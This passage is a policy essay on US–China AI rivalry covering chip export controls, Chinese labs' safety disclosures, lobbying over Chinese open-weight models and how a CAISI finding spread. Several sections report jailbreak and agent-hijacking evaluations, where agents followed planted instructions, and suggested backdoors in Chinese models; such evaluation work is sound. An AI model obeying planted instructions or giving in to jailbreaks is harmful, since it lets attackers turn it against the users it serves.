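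On that measure, they appear to be working. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies that want to buy the chips have a reason to say so, but the production figures support the claim.

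Yet 80,000 Hours finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would then have to wait

log 16 / log 4 = 2 years

before it could afford to train today's leading model, or one year if its own computing power also grew fourfold annually. The real gap is about half the shorter figure.

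National chip totals are a crude guide to this, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing laboratories. Chinese laboratories also learn from American work, which probably explains much of the remaining difference, and chip controls don't prevent that.

The American lead has not clearly grown, either. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Almost two years later, ChinaTalk estimates that China as a whole is 6 to 7 months behind. The two figures come from different methods, and China might have caught up completely without the controls. Still, the figures give little reason to hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months unless something else changes.

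One weakness is that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia instead of owning them. NDTV describes this as a harder loophole to close. The US government issued an interim rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, but it is too early to tell whether the rule has reduced these rentals. Any rule like this depends on cloud companies finding out who their customers really are, which is difficult if a Chinese developer rents through a subsidiary or reseller.

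Chip controls could reduce the danger from agents running on a Chinese company's own servers, which a ban on using Chinese models would not do. But chip controls can't affect models that people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3.

### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

Anthropic's evidence for this premise is mostly about what Chinese companies publish. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also repeats CAISI's jailbreak figures for DeepSeek and cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did.

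K2.5 was one of the most jailbreak-resistant models in *ForesightSafety Bench*, but that benchmark had no category for these weapons, so the two results are compatible. Moonshot may have trained the model carefully on the harms Chinese regulators care about most and less carefully on those that could kill the most people, which would be a reason for concern about Moonshot.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, American companies got the three highest grades: Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other two American companies, xAI and Meta, scored about the same as the Chinese ones. Both got a D, as did Zhipu and DeepSeek, while Alibaba got a D−. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they partly measure secrecy.

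Chinese institutions have written about the most serious risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets limits for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Two months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. None of these documents forces a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

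China's registration rules for public AI services are stricter in some ways than American federal law, but they mainly control content. Regulators may check what a chatbot says about Tiananmen Square and not test whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of caution about dangerous abilities than the rules are, although Zhipu then released the weights, which most leading American developers don't do with their best models.

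The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, which is that Chinese developers disclose less than the best American ones, test less for the gravest harms, and more often release weights they can't recall. It doesn't show what they would do if they were ahead. In the race model, being behind is enough to make a team choose less safety. In the first case in the table, the rival settles on a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's 0.4, though both teams have the same values. Some of the difference between Zhipu and Anthropic could likewise be due to Zhipu being behind.

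In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the AI race, participants act as governments and AI companies. Its facilitators report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that players portray the Chinese government as at least as diligent about safety as the American one, and AI companies as less responsible than either. This suggests that people who think through the race in detail worry more about the companies' incentives than about the Chinese government's values, but it isn't evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

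### The case against racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little public evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first. He thinks talk of a race could start one. If American officials believe China is racing, they will hurry and cut back regulation. Chinese officials will see this, conclude that the Americans are seeking a decisive advantage, and start racing too.

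*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, describes how the idea spread. American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over the misuse of Facebook data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Some of these people had commercial reasons to make the argument, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's more important point is that it crowds out other policies, including cooperation with China, whatever the speaker's motives.

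China may also be pursuing a different goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will be one or two years behind for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win by putting AI to use more widely. If this is right, a few months' delay for testing in America wouldn't be enough for China to win.

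Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that a government doesn't need to be aiming for superintelligence to use it if one of its companies develops it. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, according to Anthropic, and the Chinese military is already buying models. Daniel Remler, who took part in the first US–China AI dialogue in 2024, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of their most important areas of strategic competition. These points support staying ahead in general, but they don't show that each month of lead matters.

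Another objection is that the controls encourage China to stop relying on American chips. Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, but Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own chip industry. Huawei has also bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. If China had its own supply chain, American export controls would no longer constrain it, and it could sell chips to anyone.

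Anthropic answers that China was pursuing self-reliance years before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip fund. It adds that China still can't obtain the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic is right about the history, and Huawei's small share of production suggests that self-reliance is still a long way off. But the controls may have sped up that effort, because Chinese companies that could once buy Nvidia's best chips now have to buy from Huawei.

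Much of this dispute is about timing. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to matter. But if the most dangerous systems are 15 years away, export controls may give the United States a temporary lead now and leave it facing a fully independent competitor when those systems arrive. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly should therefore find the controls less attractive than Amodei does.

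The most alarming objection is that a large American lead could provoke a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. The lead would then leave less time for caution. This is speculative, but so is the danger the controls are meant to prevent. Supporters who ask for a lead "as large as possible" rarely say how large a lead would alarm Chinese leaders.

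Finally, critics say that the controls make cooperation on safety harder. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a Cold War manual disguised as technical concern about safety, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper's charge that Amodei wanted to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A state newspaper would probably have attacked the essay anyway, but Amodei made the attack easier by combining a safety appeal with a plan to keep China behind.

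Anthropic believes that talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. The best argument for this is that the controls, unlike a treaty, don't need China's consent or anyone's trust. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI say in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped, and they expect a deal only after a disaster.

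Better verification would help resolve this disagreement because it would let each country slow down without relying on a lead. Funding it would be useful whichever view of the controls is right.

### Where both governments mix safety with advantage

Washington bargains with the controls, which it wouldn't do if they were purely a safety measure. Officials weigh them against China's supply of rare earths, the metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. NDTV reports that the administration has held back from harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, and that it needs to contain China without provoking new limits on rare earths. Such decisions, like the delay in adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, are weak evidence of how dangerous officials think Chinese AI is.

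Washington has also restricted American models. After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to it worldwide. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) says that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days and that the government then limited access to OpenAI's. The episode is evidence against the view that American officials see danger only in foreign products.

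It also gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American AI, much as the House committees worry about American companies' reliance on Chinese developers. A company in Jakarta that built its product on Fable lost the model overnight because of a decision in Washington, while a company that had downloaded Kimi could keep using it.

Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its own best models. Such a limit could improve safety by making it harder for criminals abroad to get a model that is good at hacking. It would also keep valuable technology from competitors and give Chinese companies and agencies the first use of it. American officials would have trouble objecting, since they restrict chip exports for similar reasons and the limit would achieve part of what they want from a ban on Chinese models. But the limit would weaken the claim that China gives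 its models away to make other countries dependent on them.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI despite the chip controls and the quarrel over distillation, although these may have made the talks less ambitious. Less than two weeks after the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay, Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

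In September the two sides announced a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The announcement included no inspections and no limit on how fast either side could develop AI. The incident channel could still be valuable if it gets warnings to victims abroad sooner than OpenAI warned Hugging Face. That depends on companies promptly telling their governments about incidents, which the dialogue does not guarantee.

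## Who presses for and against restriction, and how findings change as they are repeated

Companies also have a lot at stake. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 launched, the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Most American AI companies that took a public position opposed a ban, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably gain the most from one. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both were privately lobbying for restrictions.

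### What companies and governments stand to gain

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others. He wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Open models also help Nvidia sell chips, because anyone who runs one needs hardware. These customers could replace some of the business Nvidia may lose as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, where developers share open models.

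The signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying from closed models. A penalty on Moonshot could fit that description, but a ban on using Kimi would not.

Microsoft (2026) posted the same letter with a longer list of signatories that included OpenAI, and Google DeepMind signed later. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and The Decoder notes that many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

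Companies that build products on other developers' models mostly want those models to be cheap. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". In mid-July Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. That is a guess, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose most of their routine business.

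OpenAI's public position has softened. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and compared the risk of building on its models to that of using Huawei's equipment. By July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI has a reason to want its Chinese rivals restricted, but Forlini suggests that it may also be worried about officials deciding which models any company can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5 went off the market.

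Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July Dario Amodei wrote that he opposed bans on open models and called such bans protectionist and ineffective. He cared more about limiting chip exports, stopping distillation and testing the safety of all models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

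Amodei's opposition to a ban is less of a commercial sacrifice for Anthropic because the chip controls and action against distillation that he supports would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter chip controls, whereas Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies. But Amodei also calls for tests of every model, which Anthropic's own models would have to pass.

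Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* reports that major AI companies or their allies bring officials new ideas for restricting open models every three to five months. Such reports of private lobbying are hard to weigh without knowing what the companies asked for. A request to restrict one dangerous model could be consistent with Amodei's public position but would be harder to reconcile with the letter OpenAI signed. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list their shares, according to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, so cheap competition threatens their valuations as well as their sales.

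Some people favour restrictions for reasons unrelated to sales. In a post summarised by The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), the commentator Philippe Lemoine describes a coalition of industry lobbyists, people who see China as a strategic threat, and people who fear losing control of advanced AI. These groups could support the same measure but disagree about what counts as success. If American customers switched from Kimi to an equally capable American model, a lobbyist might be content, while someone worried about losing control would see little benefit.

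The Chinese government wants foreigners to keep using Chinese models. In July Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI, and the foreign ministry got 29 countries, including Russia and Indonesia, to join a new body for cooperation on AI. When the ministry's spokesperson objected to the orders against DeepSeek, she was defending a Chinese company and a diplomatic project, so her objection is weak evidence that the models are safe.

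The policy may have followed the companies' practice, though. Nathan Lambert, who has visited several Chinese laboratories, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the laboratories first released their models openly to get users, attention and feedback. To his knowledge, no senior Chinese leader had publicly commented on open-source AI before that month.

### The exchange between Dean Ball and David Sacks

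Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 as its head of strategic futures. He had worked at the White House on Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. On 17 July, the day after K3 launched, he posted about it on X.

In a post that thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reprints, Ball called K3 a very good model and did not think distillation could explain its performance. He thought open models this capable probably made the world "a bit more dangerous", but not enough for people to notice. His main objections were that free models discourage the investment that pays for better ones, and that the state might end up providing AI as a public service, which he called a "dystopian hellscape".

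He then guessed that the administration would eventually realise that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could do this without a ban, by issuing guidance that spread "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin reporting that Chinese models may contain backdoors. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. Banks and other regulated companies would then back away. He added that the government probably shouldn't scare the large cloud companies out of hosting the models, because start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

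David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly Trump's AI czar, called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable, according to The AI Daily Brief. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Webull reports that Sacks wanted AI policy to rest on evidence and open competition.

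Sacks made a similar argument before Ball's post became a scandal. In a statement reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he blamed the push for controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". On 19 July he wrote that the biggest closed AI companies already dominated model revenue and now wanted the government to remove their open-source competition.

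Ball replied that he was predicting what the administration would do, not proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea. He and OpenAI both said his comments did not represent the company's position.

Ball's post seems to be a prediction, though it could easily be read as advice. He introduced the passage as a guess and ended it by saying he assumed officials would do some version of what he had described. He also said the policy's justification could be poor, which someone promoting it would be unlikely to say. But "realize" and "best strategy" suggest approval, and he detailed how much pressure would be too much. thezvi, who knows Ball's earlier writing, considers the post typical of him. thezvi also opposed a ban on Chinese models, despite putting the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10 percent.

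The prediction was a good one. Within days, a source told Axios that officials wanted to highlight possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models instead of banning them. The website disclosures that officials were discussing in November would also discourage companies from using the models without banning them.

A warning of this kind would discourage companies from using a Chinese model whether or not the model contained a backdoor. If the Federal Reserve did issue such a bulletin, a bank should ask which model the staff had tested and what they had found, because an official who only wanted banks to stop using Kimi would not need to run the test.

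Ball said that several departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their employees from using "Chinese AI", citing ill-justified claims of danger. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called him the "supreme village idiot" of AI and replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, through the democratic process.

Each was partly right. Not every restriction came from Congress, since agencies had barred DeepSeek at their own discretion in early 2025. But those bans named DeepSeek, and Ball had described them as bans on Chinese AI. Five days after Michael's post, the Secretary of Homeland Security signed the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

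The AI Daily Brief's summary of the quarrel introduced an error. It credits Sacks with pointing out that agencies had already blocked Chinese AI without much justification, but its own list of links credits Ball, as does thezvi.

Opponents of restrictions also overstate their evidence. On a podcast that month, Sacks said that labelling Chinese models as stolen would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He named Cursor and Thinking Machines as American companies that had used Kimi K2.5 as a foundation and trained it further, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Cursor did build a model on Kimi, but Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used K2.5 for some early training data, which is a much smaller reliance on it. Sacks is also a technology investor, and cheap models help the start-ups that such investors fund.

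In September, when Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace of development, Sacks told them to slow down without asking permission. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also said that a damaging cyberattack could expose AI companies to enormous liability, and that customers dislike unpredictable products. If so, a company can profit from being careful, and its commercial interest doesn't prove that its safety concerns are false.

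### How the "12 times" figure spread

In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on certain American models to follow planted instructions. Others have since described this result, or drawn conclusions from the same evaluation, in much broader terms. The table compares their wording.

| Source | What is said to be weak | What it is compared with | Gives the number? |
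|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's statement of the finding, September 2025 | "DeepSeek's most secure model (R1-0528)" | "evaluated U.S. frontier models" | Yes |
| NIST's heading above it | "DeepSeek models" | "frontier U.S. models" | No |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the same page | "foreign AI" | "American AI" | No |
| TechRepublic's headline | "DeepSeek AI Models" | "US Rivals" | No |
| House committees' letter to Airbnb, April 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | No comparison with American models | No |
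| Remler, June 2026 | "DeepSeek-based agents" | "their U.S. counterparts" | Yes |

The broadest version of the claim was there from the beginning, in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about "foreign AI", which appears on NIST's own page above the finding about R1-0528. He called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", although CAISI had tested only one foreign company, which was Chinese. A reporter who quoted only Lutnick would have repeated a claim about every foreign developer, including Mistral in France.

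NIST's heading was a reasonable summary when it was published, because R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation. The committees had less reason to attribute DeepSeek's weaknesses to Qwen, since they cited no test of Qwen.

Remler changed the finding in a less obvious way. His summary says agents based on DeepSeek's models "are 12 times more likely" than American ones to obey malicious instructions, leaving out the version, the date and the word "evaluated". By June 2026, DeepSeek had released newer models, including V4 Pro. CAISI had evaluated V4 Pro in May but reported only its capability and cost. By using the present tense, Remler therefore applied a 2025 result to models whose resistance to hijacking CAISI had not reported.

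Dropping "evaluated" matters even more, because the ratio depends on which American models a tester picks. In the public hijacking competition in which CAISI and UK AISI took part, attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against Kimi K2, 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi was therefore

4.8 / 0.5 ≈ 10 times as easy to hijack as Claude, and

4.8 / 8.5 ≈ 0.6 times as easy to hijack as Gemini.

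Kimi skipped the scenarios that needed images, so the comparison with Gemini is rough. Still, someone could cite the same competition to report that a Chinese model was ten times worse than its American counterpart or nearly twice as good.

Remler also cites the "12 times" figure to support his argument against comparing Chinese models with American ones, though the figure is such a comparison. To support that argument, he needed the share of attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek and some idea of the damage they could do.

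Beyond this figure, *Red Lines* sorts the risks into three areas: military and cyber power; censorship, surveillance and espionage; and economic dominance. Remler argues that the Chinese state's own use of AI can harm the United States, and so can other countries' dependence on Chinese models. The risk of dependence gives him a reason to worry about open weights that has little to do with jailbreaks, since even a safe model could create dependence if it were popular.

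His six recommendations are milder than his language, and none is a ban on Chinese models. He wants the Commerce Department to assess each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and CISA to issue warnings about them. He also proposes a classified testing programme, security standards for cloud companies that host untrusted models, regular reports on Chinese AI, and monthly meetings with allies. More testing would help correct claims like his about DeepSeek. But 72 hours is very little time for a careful comparison, and a hurried result could spread as widely as the September 2025 result.

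Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded the report. CNAS says it controls its own publications, does not lobby and discloses its donors. The funding does not explain the missing qualifications. Authors often shorten a finding for a summary, where space is tight and a striking number is useful.

Remler could have made the claim accurate with a few more words, by writing that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models CAISI tested in 2025.

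Claims about cost have changed in a similar way. NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In their joint report of November 2026, the House committees warned that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Both statements may be true, because the models differ and a model with a low price per token may use more tokens to finish a task. But officials have cited the high cost of Chinese AI as a weakness and its low cost as a threat. A company choosing a model should measure what its own tasks cost.

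### What an interest does to a claim

Lambert observes that developers have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, and their competitors have a reason to exaggerate the risks. These incentives make a company's claim, by itself, weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's model is dangerous. A company that competes with the rival would announce the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the probability of danger is

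0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

When a danger isn't real, a laboratory with nothing to gain might announce it only 10 percent of the time. Its announcement would raise the probability that the danger is real to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent. The competitor's announcement is still evidence of a real danger, but much weaker.

If the competitor published its prompts and scores, anyone with the model's weights could repeat the test. A false claim could then embarrass the competitor, so the chance that it would make one might fall to 20 percent, and the probability of danger after the announcement would be about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the details of a test matter more than the motives of the company that ran it. Anthropic had a similar interest in its unpublished bioweapons test of DeepSeek and its study of GLM-5.3, but the GLM-5.3 study deserves more weight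 because it reported the number of attempts and successes.

Repeating a test can't correct a biased choice of which models to test. If an American company tested only Chinese open-weight models, a government laboratory that repeated its tests would get the same results and still not know whether the models' Chinese origin affected them.

Public bodies have interests too. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing. Its mixed results for GLM-5.2 are reassuring, because an agency determined to condemn Chinese models would have had little reason to publish them. But CAISI's head resigned in July 2026 after three months. Frequent changes of leadership could make it harder for staff to resist political pressure, although no report showed that he had left in protest.

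The table compares some of the main claims from industry with what public bodies have reported.

| Claim from industry | What public bodies have reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: DeepSeek R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests | CAISI found that R1-0528, a later version, answered 94 percent of malicious requests when jailbroken | Confirmed |
| Anthropic: GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, much like Mythos Preview | CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems | Broadly confirmed |
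| NowSecure: DeepSeek's iPhone app had serious security and privacy flaws | South Korea's privacy regulator reported a related fault, the transfer of prompts to Volcengine without consent | Partly confirmed |
| CrowdStrike: the attacker in the Korean bank breaches used a DeepSeek model | Korean officials saw signs of AI use but had not established that AI carried out the attacks | Qualified |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: Chinese developers distilled their models | Three US security agencies agreed and named more companies, but published no underlying records | Endorsed without public proof |
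| CrowdStrike: political terms make R1's code less secure | CAISI's published DeepSeek findings don't cover this | Not tested |
| Anthropic: distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards | The agencies' advisory gives no test of this | Not tested |
| Nvidia and other signatories: open models strengthen cybersecurity | UK AISI measured the models' hacking ability, not whether defenders gain more than attackers | Not tested |

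It is hard to tell how much the agencies' support strengthens the distillation claim. The NSA's advisory adds a great deal to Anthropic's account if the agency has its own evidence that Moonshot copied Claude, but little if it relied mainly on logs that Anthropic supplied, since both accounts would then rest on largely the same evidence. The agencies could help outsiders judge this, without revealing secret sources, by saying which of their findings came from the companies and which they had checked independently.
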